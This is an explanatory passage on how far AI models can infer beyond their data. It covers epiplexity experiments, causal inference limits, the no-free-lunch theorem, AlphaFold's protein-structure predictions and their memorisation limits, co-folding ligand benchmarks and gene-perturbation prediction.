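Finzi and colleagues first tested these ideas on cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes one step at a time, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the next colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The researchers ran three of these rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained transformers to predict the last row from the first.

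| Rule | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low |
| 30 | high | low |
| 54 | medium | high |

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. After 48 steps the colour changes cancel out, leaving the original row shifted 48 places, and the networks quickly learned to predict the result. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results were effectively random for them. Rule 54 produces small patterns that move along the row and collide, and the networks improved slowly on it throughout training. Under all three rules the first row determines the last, so an observer with unlimited computing power could predict it exactly.

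In another experiment, the researchers hid part of the input. They ran rule 30 for only four steps on rows of 32 cells and removed the first *h* cells, from 0 to 5, from the row given to the network. If five cells are missing, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible starting rows. One way to predict the output is to run the rule on each possible row and discard those whose results conflict with the output cells already revealed. The computation the networks needed grew exponentially with *h*, which is consistent with this method. The program that generated the data only ran the rule forwards, so the networks had to learn to reason backwards for themselves.

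Training did not recover the missing information. The loss settled at *h* bits, the same number the researchers had removed. More computation helped the networks use the cells they had, but could not reduce the loss below *h* bits.

An easier task used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. A table gave the probability of each symbol given the one before it, and the researchers hid some of its rows from the networks. To predict well, a network had to use the rows it received and estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols had followed which so far. The networks learned to do both, and their final loss matched the theoretical best. The program that generated the sequences had the full table and did not need to estimate anything. Sutskever described the same gap between writing a detective novel and solving the crime in it.

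The order of the data can also matter, although it does not affect ordinary entropy. The researchers trained networks on records of human chess games, with the final position placed either before or after the moves. Inferring the moves from the final position is harder than the straightforward task of working out the position from the moves. Networks that received the position first had a higher loss but also a higher estimated epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, they matched the other networks on chess puzzles and were much better at judging which side was ahead.

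### What epiplexity leaves unsettled

The chess result suggests that structure learned on one task can help with another, but Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee this. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure is relevant to a new task. For example, a network could learn a lot about the moving patterns of rule 54 without getting any better at medicine.

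Their proofs also establish less than their experiments do. They prove that some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, a rate they acknowledge is very slow, but the proof doesn't give an example of such data. They think there is no general limit on how far epiplexity can exceed the length of the generating program, but they have not proved it.

More computing power can also make epiplexity fall. When the researchers let networks predict intermediate rows of rule 54, epiplexity dropped abruptly above a certain amount of computation, probably because the networks had started to simulate the rule step by step. The researchers expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where an exact simulation would require far too much computation.

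Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, applies the measure to markets and emphasises how much a dataset's epiplexity depends on the learner. A model might learn about financial crises from simulated prices, but the epiplexity of those prices can collapse if the model also receives the simulator's code.

Earlier researchers had questioned the data processing inequality on similar grounds, pointing out that decrypted text is more useful than encrypted text to a reader with limited computing power. A blog post by lydianottingham defends the inequality against such challenges. Finzi and colleagues claim that the inequality does not measure what a limited learner can use, not that it is false. The inequality still means that computation cannot supply a fact about the world if the original data carry no information about it.

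### Two drugs with identical records

Facts about cause and effect are often missing in this way, even from very large datasets. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two different causal systems produce the same observations. Suppose records show only who took a drug and who recovered. Half the patients took the drug and half recovered, with no correlation between the two.

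The drug may be useless. But it may also help some patients, if there are four equally common types:

| Patient type | Takes the drug by choice | Recovers without it | Recovers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| D | yes | yes | yes |

The drug makes a difference only to type B, and patients of that type never choose to take it. The records therefore look the same as they would for a useless drug, but giving the drug to everyone would have a different effect:

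| | Useless drug | Helpful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and recovered | 25% | 25% |
| Took the drug and did not recover | 25% | 25% |
| Did not take it and recovered | 25% | 25% |
| Did not take it and did not recover | 25% | 25% |
| Would recover if everyone took it | 50% | 75% |
| Would recover if nobody took it | 50% | 50% |

Unlike a billion more records of patients making their own choices, a trial that assigned the drug at random would distinguish these possibilities, because some patients of type B would then take it.

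### The causal hierarchy theorem

This example illustrates a general result about three kinds of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls seeing, doing and imagining. For a drug, a seeing question is how often people who take it recover, a doing question is what would happen if everyone took it, and an imagining question is whether a particular patient who took it and died would have lived without it.

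Anyone who knows the answers to all questions about imagining can also answer those about doing, and anyone who can answer those can answer the questions about seeing. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains the last step by treating observation as an experiment in which nobody intervenes. In the other direction, the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that, for almost every causal system, complete data about seeing cannot answer some questions about doing, and complete data about doing cannot answer some questions about imagining. "Almost every" means that a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

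For every causal system, there is another that produces the same observations but responds differently to at least one intervention, so observational data alone can never determine the effects of every intervention. For example, if the observed variables are correlated, a single hidden cause could produce exactly the same correlations without any of the variables affecting each other. More observational data or computing power cannot remove this limit.

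*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a business that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The business cannot find out from sales data alone, because customers may change their behaviour in response. It could raise the price in a few shops and measure the effect.

Even perfect trials leave open some questions about what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment. Suppose a trial finds that half of patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may affect nobody, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. The trial cannot show which case is true, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

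### How records can answer a causal question

Bareinboim and colleagues note that their theorem still allows learning about causes from observations, but only with an assumption that the observations cannot supply.

In this example, 40% of patients would survive if nobody took the drug, and 25% would survive if everyone did. Yet 74% of the patients who actually took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to people with high blood pressure, so it mostly reaches the patients it can help.

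Suppose the records include blood pressure, and an analyst assumes that nothing else influences both the prescription and survival. The analyst can then compare treated and untreated patients within each blood-pressure group. In the example, 23.75% of people have high blood pressure, and all of those who took the drug survived. Among people without high blood pressure, only about 1.6% of those who took it survived. If everyone took the drug, the survival rate would be

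0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6% ≈ 25%

The same calculation for untreated patients gives 40%. Both figures match what a trial would find, so the drug's effect is identifiable from the records under the analyst's assumption, even though a simple comparison gave the wrong direction for the effect. But if doctors had also relied on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looked, the calculation could be wrong and nothing in the records would show it.

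A language model's training text includes passive observations and also reports of trials and experiments, which provide evidence about the effects of interventions. When Co-Scientist proposed drugs for liver scarring, it could draw on other scientists' experiments as well as on correlations. A model can use such results, but the theorem still limits what the model can conclude about interventions that nobody has tried and that no known mechanism covers.

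### The no-free-lunch theorem

Prediction also requires assumptions, even when cause and effect do not matter. In 1996 the American researcher David Wolpert published a proof of the no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on cases outside their training data. On yes-or-no questions, none does better on average than guessing.

The 256 rules for cellular automata provide a small example. Suppose a learner has seen the next colour for six of the eight patterns and must predict it for the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen:

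| Rule that fits | Next colour for one unseen pattern | Next colour for the other | Correct answers if the learner predicts black for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | black | black | 2 |
| B | black | white | 1 |
| C | white | black | 1 |
| D | white | white | 0 |

If the four rules are equally likely, the learner will get one answer out of two right on average whatever it predicts, the same as flipping a coin. A more capable learner therefore has no advantage.

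The theorem is correct, but it assumes a world with almost no patterns. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible 20-bit inputs. A yes-or-no rule can give either answer for each input, so there are about 2^1,000,000 such rules. Fewer than 2^1,001 of them can be described in 1,000 bits or less. A rule picked at random would therefore almost certainly be a list of about a million unrelated answers that nobody could shorten much.

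The laws of physics and the grammar of a language are much more regular than that. A learner that favors simple rules, as Solomonoff induction does, can do far better than chance in a world this regular. The same preference makes it do worse on irregular rules, but this matters little if such rules seldom occur.

The theorem still means that every learner needs some inductive bias, like those that led the parentheses networks to different rules.

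### Which view each result supports

The work on epiplexity supports the view that existing data contain far more than anyone has extracted from them. If learning is limited by computing power, a stronger model could find new structure in the same records. The blood-pressure example also supports this view, since a better analysis reversed the drug's apparent effect without any new observations.

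The causal hierarchy theorem and the loss that never fell below *h* bits both support the view that missing observations set the limit on what a model can infer. But neither shows how many open scientific questions are limited in this way. That number depends on what researchers have already measured and which assumptions they can justify.

Mathematics provides little support for the view that a model can only match the people it learned from. A model minimizes its loss by reproducing the probabilities of its source, but the networks that estimated missing rows had to learn a method their source never used. This does not prove that training on human text produces superhuman ability, because those experiments used simple artificial data and a model may lack the capacity or training to learn the necessary methods.

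Epiplexity supports the view that AI can produce the data it lacks when the rules are known, because it explains how self-play can teach a model so much in those cases. The data processing inequality shows why other questions still need a laboratory. The no-free-lunch theorem does not favor any of the four views, because it applies to human scientists as much as to machines.

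## Protein structure, where existing data nearly fix the answer

Predicting protein structure is the best-known scientific problem that existing data could largely solve once someone built the right model. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds, and biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading a protein's sequence is cheap, but measuring its shape can take months or years of laboratory work. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system, predicted many proteins' shapes from their sequences about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

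### Why the sequence nearly determines the shape

In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues reported that an unfolded enzyme could fold back into its working form on its own. Its sequence must therefore have been enough to determine its shape. As Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) explain in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, the principle named after Anfinsen holds that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, roughly the most stable one.

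In principle, anyone who knew the physics well enough could calculate the shape from the sequence. This is difficult because there are so many possible shapes, and the energy of each is hard to calculate accurately. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A sequence can therefore determine a protein's shape even when no one is yet able to work it out.

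Existing records make the search for a protein's structure much easier. Proteins with a common ancestor often keep nearly the same fold even after their sequences have drifted apart, so somebody may have already measured the structure of a new sequence's relative. Even if nobody has, the relatives' sequences contain evidence about which residues touch.

### How related sequences reveal which residues touch

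To compare a protein with its relatives, biologists write the sequences in rows so that matching residues fall in the same column. This is a multiple sequence alignment. Here is an invented one for a chain of six residues, with a letter for each kind of amino acid:

| Relative | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M | K | L | A | D | G |
| B | M | K | L | S | D | G |
| C | M | D | L | A | K | G |
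| D | M | D | L | S | K | G |
| E | M | K | V | A | D | G |
| F | M | K | V | S | D | G |
| G | M | D | V | A | K | G |
| H | M | D | V | S | K | G |

Lysine (K) is positively charged and aspartate (D) is negatively charged. Whenever position 2 is K, position 5 is D, and the other way round. If these two residues touch in the folded protein, their opposite charges attract. A mutation that replaced the K with a second D would make them repel, and the protein might no longer fold properly. Over many generations, the surviving lineages tend to be those in which both residues changed, a pattern biologists call coevolution.

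Biologists can use mutual information to measure the link between two columns. The formula compares how often each pair of letters occurs together with how often it would do so by chance:

*I* = Σ *p*(a, b) log₂ [*p*(a, b) / (*p*(a) *p*(b))]

In columns 2 and 5, the only combinations are K with D and D with K, and each makes up half of the rows. If the columns were unrelated, each combination would make up a quarter. The mutual information is therefore

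½ log₂(½ / ¼) + ½ log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit

In columns 2 and 3, each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the rows, as expected by chance, so the mutual information is zero. The same is true of every other pair except columns 2 and 5. The alignment suggests that the chain bends to bring positions 2 and 5 together.

With too few relatives, this signal can't be distinguished from coincidence. If biologists knew only relatives A and H, all four columns that vary would change together. Six pairs of positions would seem to be linked, and the data would not show which link was real.

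A longer protein has many more pairs of positions that could match by chance. A chain of 200 residues has 19,900 pairs. Suppose every column varies at random between two equally common letters. With 10 relatives, two unrelated columns have about a 1 in 512 chance of matching perfectly, so about 39 pairs will look linked by chance. With 30 relatives, the expected number falls to about 0.00004, so extra sequences rule out false contacts much as extra letters rule out false keys to a cipher.

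In real alignments, related proteins share mutations because they share ancestors, and changes in touching residues rarely match perfectly. If one residue touches a second, which touches a third, the first and third may also vary together without touching. Researchers had developed statistical methods to separate direct links from indirect ones years before AlphaFold 2.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

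*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaFold first searches databases for relatives of the target sequence and aligns them. The team built one of these databases, which contains about 2.2 billion protein sequences, including many from soil and seawater. AlphaFold also looks for measured structures of related proteins to use as templates, but it can work without them.

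The network keeps two tables. One holds the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The other, the pairwise representation, holds a set of numbers for every pair of residues, so a protein of 200 residues has 40,000 entries. A part of the network called the Evoformer refines both tables in 48 successive blocks.

In each block, the network uses the alignment to update its estimates about pairs. This resembles the mutual information calculation, except that the designers did not specify which statistic to use. During training, they hid or changed some letters in the alignment and had the network restore them. In the toy example, a network could fill in a missing D at position 5 from the K at position 2.

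The Evoformer also compares pairs of residues with each other. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. To help the network learn such constraints, each block updates every pair using the other two sides of each triangle it belongs to. The updated pairs then influence how the network processes the alignment.

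Next, the structure module turns these estimates into a shape. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece, and all the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. The module moves and rotates them in several rounds. It does not have to keep neighbouring residues joined, so it can adjust every part of the protein at once. It then works out the positions of the remaining atoms and gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100.

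In a step called recycling, the network takes its own output as an extra input and repeats the process. To see how a prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues extracted a structure after each of the 48 blocks in four passes, 192 structures in all. The network reached the final shape of one protein within the first few blocks, but for a difficult coronavirus protein it rearranged the pieces many times and needed nearly all of the blocks.

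A standard physics program then corrects small violations, such as bonds of impossible length. This makes the structure more realistic but does not improve its measured accuracy.

### How accurate the predictions are

In CASP14, the 2020 round of a biennial competition in predicting protein structures, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entrant's was 2.8 ångströms. Entrants were given only the proteins' sequences and had to predict structures that experimenters had measured but not yet published. The error is the typical distance between the predicted and measured backbone positions when the two structures are overlaid, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues.

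The system also did well outside the competition. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains whose structures were newer than its training data and had no close match in that data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, measured over whole chains rather than the separate sections that CASP often uses.

Accuracy depended on the alignment, as the toy example would suggest. It fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, adjusted for near-duplicates, but rose little beyond about 100. (The toy example also has 30 relatives, but that is a coincidence.) Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but not to refine it.

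They also repeated the CASP14 predictions with fewer sequences, scoring each prediction from 0 to 100 by how many residues fell close to their measured positions. Removing either of two large sequence collections lowered the average score by less than one point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points, probably because those proteins had few relatives in the remaining databases.

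Later systems have had little room to improve on single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report almost no gain between the 2022 and 2024 competitions, even though DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 between them. They think most predictions already match the measured structures as closely as measurement error allows. For three proteins in the 2024 round, predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to the experimental structures. The remaining errors were mostly in large proteins. Of the 21 targets with a best score below 90, 18 came from proteins of at least 500 residues.

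### How much came from data and how much from design

AlphaFold 2 learned protein shapes from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive where scientists have deposited measured structures since 1971. In *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data*, Listgarten (2024) puts the model's training set at about 170,000 proteins. Many entries repeat the same protein, and Jumper and colleagues counted about 100,000 distinct ones. Listgarten also cites an estimate that replacing the archive would cost about $20 billion, or very roughly $100,000 a structure.

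This is very little data by the standards of language models, and the network's design helped make up for it. For example, rotating a protein does not change its shape. The designers built this rule into the network instead of teaching it by adding rotated copies of every structure to the training set. Listgarten argues that the two methods supply the same information, and that in both cases it comes from a person. The triangle updates also gave the network some of the geometry it would otherwise have had to learn. These design choices are examples of the inductive biases described earlier.

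The designers left much else for the network to learn. For example, AlphaFold 2 correctly forms the hydrogen bonds that help hold a folded protein together, although nobody gave it a formula for scoring them. Jumper and colleagues tested the network by removing one component at a time and found that many components contributed to its accuracy. The credit can't be meaningfully split into percentages for design and data, because the design affects how much the network can learn from each structure.

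The AlphaFold 2 team also generated some of the model's training data. They used an early version to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences with no known structure and kept the most confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, with 75% of its examples coming from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. This step improved accuracy considerably, though the network could reach high accuracy without it. The added examples were only partly synthetic because, as Listgarten points out, their sequences were real.

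Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) note in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* that AlphaFold 3 relies less on the alignment than AlphaFold 2 did and drops several rules about how amino acids fit together. But it also trained on a wider range of measured structures, along with predictions from AlphaFold 2. More data may therefore have replaced some of the original design, although AlphaFold 2's predictions depended on that design.

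### Why protein folding was an unusual problem

Listgarten calls AlphaFold 2 an extremely rare success and argues that protein structure was perhaps the only problem in biology that DeepMind could have solved so well. The problem was easy to state as a calculation, with a sequence as the input and atom positions as the output. Scientists had spent decades collecting suitable data. Researchers could also measure success precisely, in terms people could interpret, on structures the model had not seen. CASP tested predictions blind, which made exaggerated claims hard to sustain. Few of these conditions hold for problems such as predicting how a cell will respond to a drug.

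Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, likewise credits decades of laboratory work and earlier statistical methods, as well as DeepMind's neural networks. This history gives some support to both of the first two views of the data limit. A better model drew answers from public records that other researchers had studied for years, without new kinds of measurement, but those records came from an enormous programme of observation. According to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, experiments had covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins. AlphaFold 2 used what the measured proteins had in common to predict the structure of much of the rest.

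Far less data exists for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that also folds into complex shapes. Listgarten reports 1,663 known RNA structures in 2022, about a hundredth of the number of proteins that AlphaFold 2 trained on. For the 42 RNA targets in the 2024 competition, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that almost all predictions were poor when no related structure was available, and that deep learning did no better than older methods. They consider the shortage of training structures the most likely reason. However, different forces hold RNA together, so its structure may also be harder to predict than a protein's, even with equal data.

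How an antibody attaches to a virus is harder to predict because the evolutionary evidence is missing. When two proteins have worked together for millions of years, mutations in one can lead to matching changes in the other. An antibody and a virus have no such shared history, because the body develops antibodies within weeks of an infection. In the 2024 competition, the best group on these targets combined a physics-based method with many AlphaFold runs, but its predictions were still poor for three of the eight targets.

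### Proteins that switch between two folds

A few proteins have more than one stable shape, which makes them a good test of what AlphaFold learned. One of these fold switchers, RfaH, helps bacteria read their genes. One end of RfaH first forms spirals called helices, then refolds into a flat arrangement called a sheet when RfaH attaches to the machinery that copies DNA into RNA.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 fold switchers whose structures had probably been in AlphaFold's training data. They used several versions of AlphaFold 2, two methods designed to make its predictions more varied, and AlphaFold 3. A protein counted as a success if the more than 280,000 predictions included matches for both of its known shapes. Together, the methods succeeded for 32 proteins (35%). AlphaFold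 3 alone succeeded for seven, even when the researchers included molecules the proteins bind to.

The team then made about 280,000 more predictions for seven proteins, each with a shape that was probably absent from AlphaFold's training data. Five were distant relatives of RfaH, and another was an artificial protein that changes shape with temperature. The last was a human protein whose sequence is 80% identical to that of a protein with a completely different shape, although nobody has shown that it switches between the two. Chakravarty and colleagues counted one success, the relative most similar to the RfaH in the training data.

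The drop from 35% to one in seven is weaker evidence than it looks. If AlphaFold succeeded with 35% of all fold switchers, it would still get at most one of seven right about 24% of the time. Five of the seven proteins also belong to the same family, so they are not independent tests. One of the methods predicted both shapes for four of these five, but with low confidence, and it wrongly predicted a second shape for two relatives that have only one.

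An experiment with the switching end of RfaH is more convincing. In the laboratory, this piece forms a sheet on its own. Chakravarty and colleagues gave a version of AlphaFold 2 only the piece's sequence, with no related sequences and no recycling. All 25 predictions were helices, the shape the piece has in the complete protein and probably in the training data. For the complete protein, the network predicted a sheet from the alignment on its first pass, but changed it to helices during recycling. The researchers conclude that AlphaFold had memorised the helices.

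Schafer and Porter (2024) tested eight fold-switching proteins on a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on fewer structures. They concluded in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* that some of AlphaFold 2's earlier successes depended on its training set.

A lack of information is only part of the explanation. An earlier analysis had found evidence for both shapes in the alignments of 56 of the 92 proteins, but AlphaFold 2 missed the second shape in 35 of them. A method that used the alignments better might therefore find more of the second shapes without new measurements. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that more recent models also tend to predict one main shape and often predict alternatives poorly.

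Brenda Rubenstein of Brown University, who was not involved in the tests, welcomed their rigour. But she told Chemistry World that her own team had used these models successfully on difficult proteins and that she would not bet too heavily against machine learning.

### Evidence that AlphaFold learned an energy function

Another set of results is hard to explain by memorisation. Roney and Ovchinnikov suggested that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like an energy function, which scores how well a sequence fits a shape. On this account, the alignment helps the network find roughly the right shape among an enormous number of possibilities, and the learned function then guides the refinement. By "energy" they mean a score that is best near the true structure, and they do not claim that the network calculates physical energy.

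To test this, they took 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures of varying quality. They gave AlphaFold 2 the protein's sequence and one candidate as a template, but no alignment. They removed the template's own sequence and most of the detail that might reveal it. They then combined AlphaFold's confidence scores with a measure of how closely its output matched the candidate.

If AlphaFold had learned to judge shapes, this score should rank the candidates from worst to best. AlphaFold's ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the true ranking (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.831 for a specialised neural network and 0.760 for Rosetta, a widely used program with a hand-designed energy function. But AlphaFold's own predictions for these proteins were poor when it had neither an alignment nor a template.

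Some of these proteins may have been in AlphaFold's training data, so Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on proteins from CASP14. AlphaFold was significantly better at picking the best candidate than every method entered in that part of the competition. In another experiment, they used one copy of AlphaFold to propose shapes and a second to score them. This method used no alignments and substantially improved the predictions for 50 of 123 proteins.

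Chakravarty and colleagues later applied the same kind of scoring to fold switchers. They gave AlphaFold 2 both real shapes of each protein to test whether it scored the more stable one higher. It did so half the time, no better than chance.

These findings are compatible. Many of the candidates in the earlier test were badly folded, and rough rules about how proteins fit together could be enough to reject them. But the two shapes of a fold switcher are both well folded and may differ little in energy. AlphaFold seems to have learned general rules about what makes a shape plausible, but they are not precise enough to replace the laws of physics.

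### Binding sites that should reject a molecule

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug designers want to know where and how a small molecule, called a ligand, will bind. Co-folding systems such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shape of a protein and the position of its ligand together. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions without being given the binding site. The best earlier result that Masters and colleagues cite was 38%.

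Masters and colleagues tested whether such systems rely on the forces between the protein and the ligand. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. In three separate tests, they replaced all 11 residues that touch the ATP. They first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed most of the attraction. They then used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket. In the third test, they replaced each residue with one of very different size and chemistry. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

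| Binding site | Share of simulation with ATP bound | Where four co-folding models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | In the site |
| All glycine | 42% | In the site, in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | In or near the site, and entirely inside it for two models |
| Dissimilar residues | 0% | In the site, in much the same position |

The glycine result is not clearly wrong, since ATP was also bound for part of the simulation. The other two results are much harder to defend. In some of the predicted structures, atoms from the protein and the ATP overlapped.

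All four models had trained on CDK2 with ATP, so the team repeated the tests on MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a structure absent from their training data. Three models placed the inhibitor correctly in the original protein and kept it there after every change to the binding site. The team then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 more proteins with ligands. In more than half of the cases where it placed the ligand correctly in the original protein, it kept the same position after the site was altered.

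Changes to the ligand produced more varied results. ATP has a strong negative charge, which helps hold it in its pocket. When Masters and colleagues replaced the charged part with positive groups, two models eventually moved that part of the molecule out, but the other two barely responded. In another test, they blocked the parts of a glucose molecule that form hydrogen bonds. Chai-1, one of the four models, moved the glucose away after the first change, while AlphaFold 3 moved it only gradually. In the simulations, the glucose stayed bound 81% of the time after one change and 6% after two.

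The researchers suggest that the model gives nearly the same answer for altered binding sites because most of its input has not changed. A protein with 11 changed residues still has the same closest relatives, so a database search probably returns the same alignment and templates as before.

Nature would hardly ever produce a protein with all of these changes, so the test is far out of distribution. A model could fail it and still be useful for ordinary proteins. But drug designers often need to know the effect of a small change to a molecule or a binding site, and a model whose predictions don't respond to drastic changes may well be wrong about subtle ones. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) describes a similar problem for proteins without ligands, where the predicted shapes stay the same after mutations that should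 disrupt them.

### Ligand positions unlike the training data

A high average score can hide this weakness if most test cases resemble the training data. To measure this effect, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark Runs N' Poses, described in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*. It contains 2,600 measured protein–ligand combinations, all released after the training data for four leading models, including AlphaFold 3, was collected.

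For each case, the researchers looked for the most similar example in the training data. They calculated similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two had in common by a measure of how closely the ligands overlapped in shape and chemistry. If 80% of the pocket matched and the ligands overlapped by 50%, the similarity was 40%. All four models succeeded less often on cases that were less similar to the training data.

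When the researchers gave a conventional physics-based program the correct protein shape and pocket location, it did about equally well at every level of similarity, which suggests that the unfamiliar cases were not simply harder. The co-folding models also usually predicted the protein correctly. AlphaFold 3 predicted the arrangement of the pocket accurately in 92% of cases, so the main difficulty was placing a ligand in a way that was absent from the training data.

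Copying could account for many of the successes. Škrinjar and colleagues took the most similar training example, moved its ligand into the new protein and adjusted the fit. For familiar cases, this came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate when they judged only the ligand's position. The comparison somewhat overstates how well copying works, because they used the correct answer to choose which example to copy.

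Most test cases are also familiar. About 75% of the ligands in the benchmark had a similarity above 50%, as did 87% of the cases in the standard test on which AlphaFold 3 scored 81%. That score is therefore little evidence of how well AlphaFold 3 would do with an entirely new kind of drug.

More data of the same sort did not help much. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1, so more of the test cases resembled its training data, but it was not noticeably better on the cases that didn't. Variety did seem to help. The models did better with ligands that had more than 100 close counterparts in the training data, such as molecules that many different proteins use, whereas most drug-like molecules appear with only a few proteins.

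Models have more kinds of evidence for predicting how a protein folds than for predicting how a drug binds to it. Evolution has in effect tested billions of protein sequences, and the ones that survived contain evidence about which residues touch. A newly designed drug has no such history with its target, so models have to learn how it binds from measured structures alone, which cover only a tiny part of the range of possible molecules.

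*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) reports more encouraging results for Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Each of three co-folding models placed between 90% and 92% of 489 ligands in the right area of the protein, compared with 80% for a conventional program. The researchers also conclude that the models can accurately predict the positions of ligands unlike those in their training data.

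That seems to conflict with the findings of Škrinjar and colleagues, but the Mac1 test covered hundreds of ligands on a single protein, while Runs N' Poses covered many proteins. Finding the right area is also easier than finding the exact position, and Škrinjar and colleagues agree that the models are usually good at finding the area. A drug company working on a well-studied protein might therefore get good predictions even for new molecules, though it could not assume the same for an unfamiliar target. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* (2025) found that co-folding models generally beat older methods but still had trouble with new ways of binding.

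Škrinjar and colleagues think progress will require better models and more varied data. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures, and the OpenBind project plans to measure new ones on a large scale. Models could also learn from physical simulations, which would add information that the measured structures lack.

AlphaFold 2 may already be changing which proteins scientists choose to measure. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 structures in the PDB. Before AlphaFold 2's release in 2021, the share of projects on proteins unlike any already in the PDB had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which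 it made confident predictions. Other causes are hard to rule out, but if the pattern continues, future models will have more varied structures to learn from.

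## Cells, life outcomes and rare storms, where the data leave much open

AlphaFold 2 learned from an unusually rich set of protein structures and sequences. Scientists have much less data on how a cell responds when one of its genes changes, on why one family loses its home and a similar family does not, and on the strongest storms. Models fall short in all three areas, but for different reasons, so a remedy for one may do little for another.

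### More combinations than laboratories can test

A gene's activity, or expression, is roughly the number of RNA copies a cell makes from it. Biologists can use CRISPR tools to raise or lower a chosen gene's activity, a change they call a perturbation, and then count the RNA copies of all the other genes. Many hope to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts the effects of perturbations, so that researchers could search for treatments on a computer.

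Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so altering each one in a single type of cell would take 20,000 perturbations. Some treatments and diseases involve several genes at once, and the number of pairs is

20,000 × 19,999 / 2 = 199,990,000

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, recently measured about 1,000 cells per perturbation. At that rate, a billion cells would cover a million pairs of genes, or 0.5% of all possible pairs, and only in one of the body's thousands of cell types. There are also about 1.3 trillion sets of three genes.

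If a model could predict the results for gene pairs from the results for single genes, laboratories could skip testing most pairs. Researchers have tested models on this task, among others.

### Simple formulas against neural networks

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared seven neural networks with some deliberately crude methods for predicting the effects of gene perturbations. Five of the networks were foundation models, already trained on data from many cells before the researchers adapted them to this task.

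One test used cancer cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The networks trained on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. For comparison, they used an additive formula:

level with A and B raised = level with A + level with B − normal level

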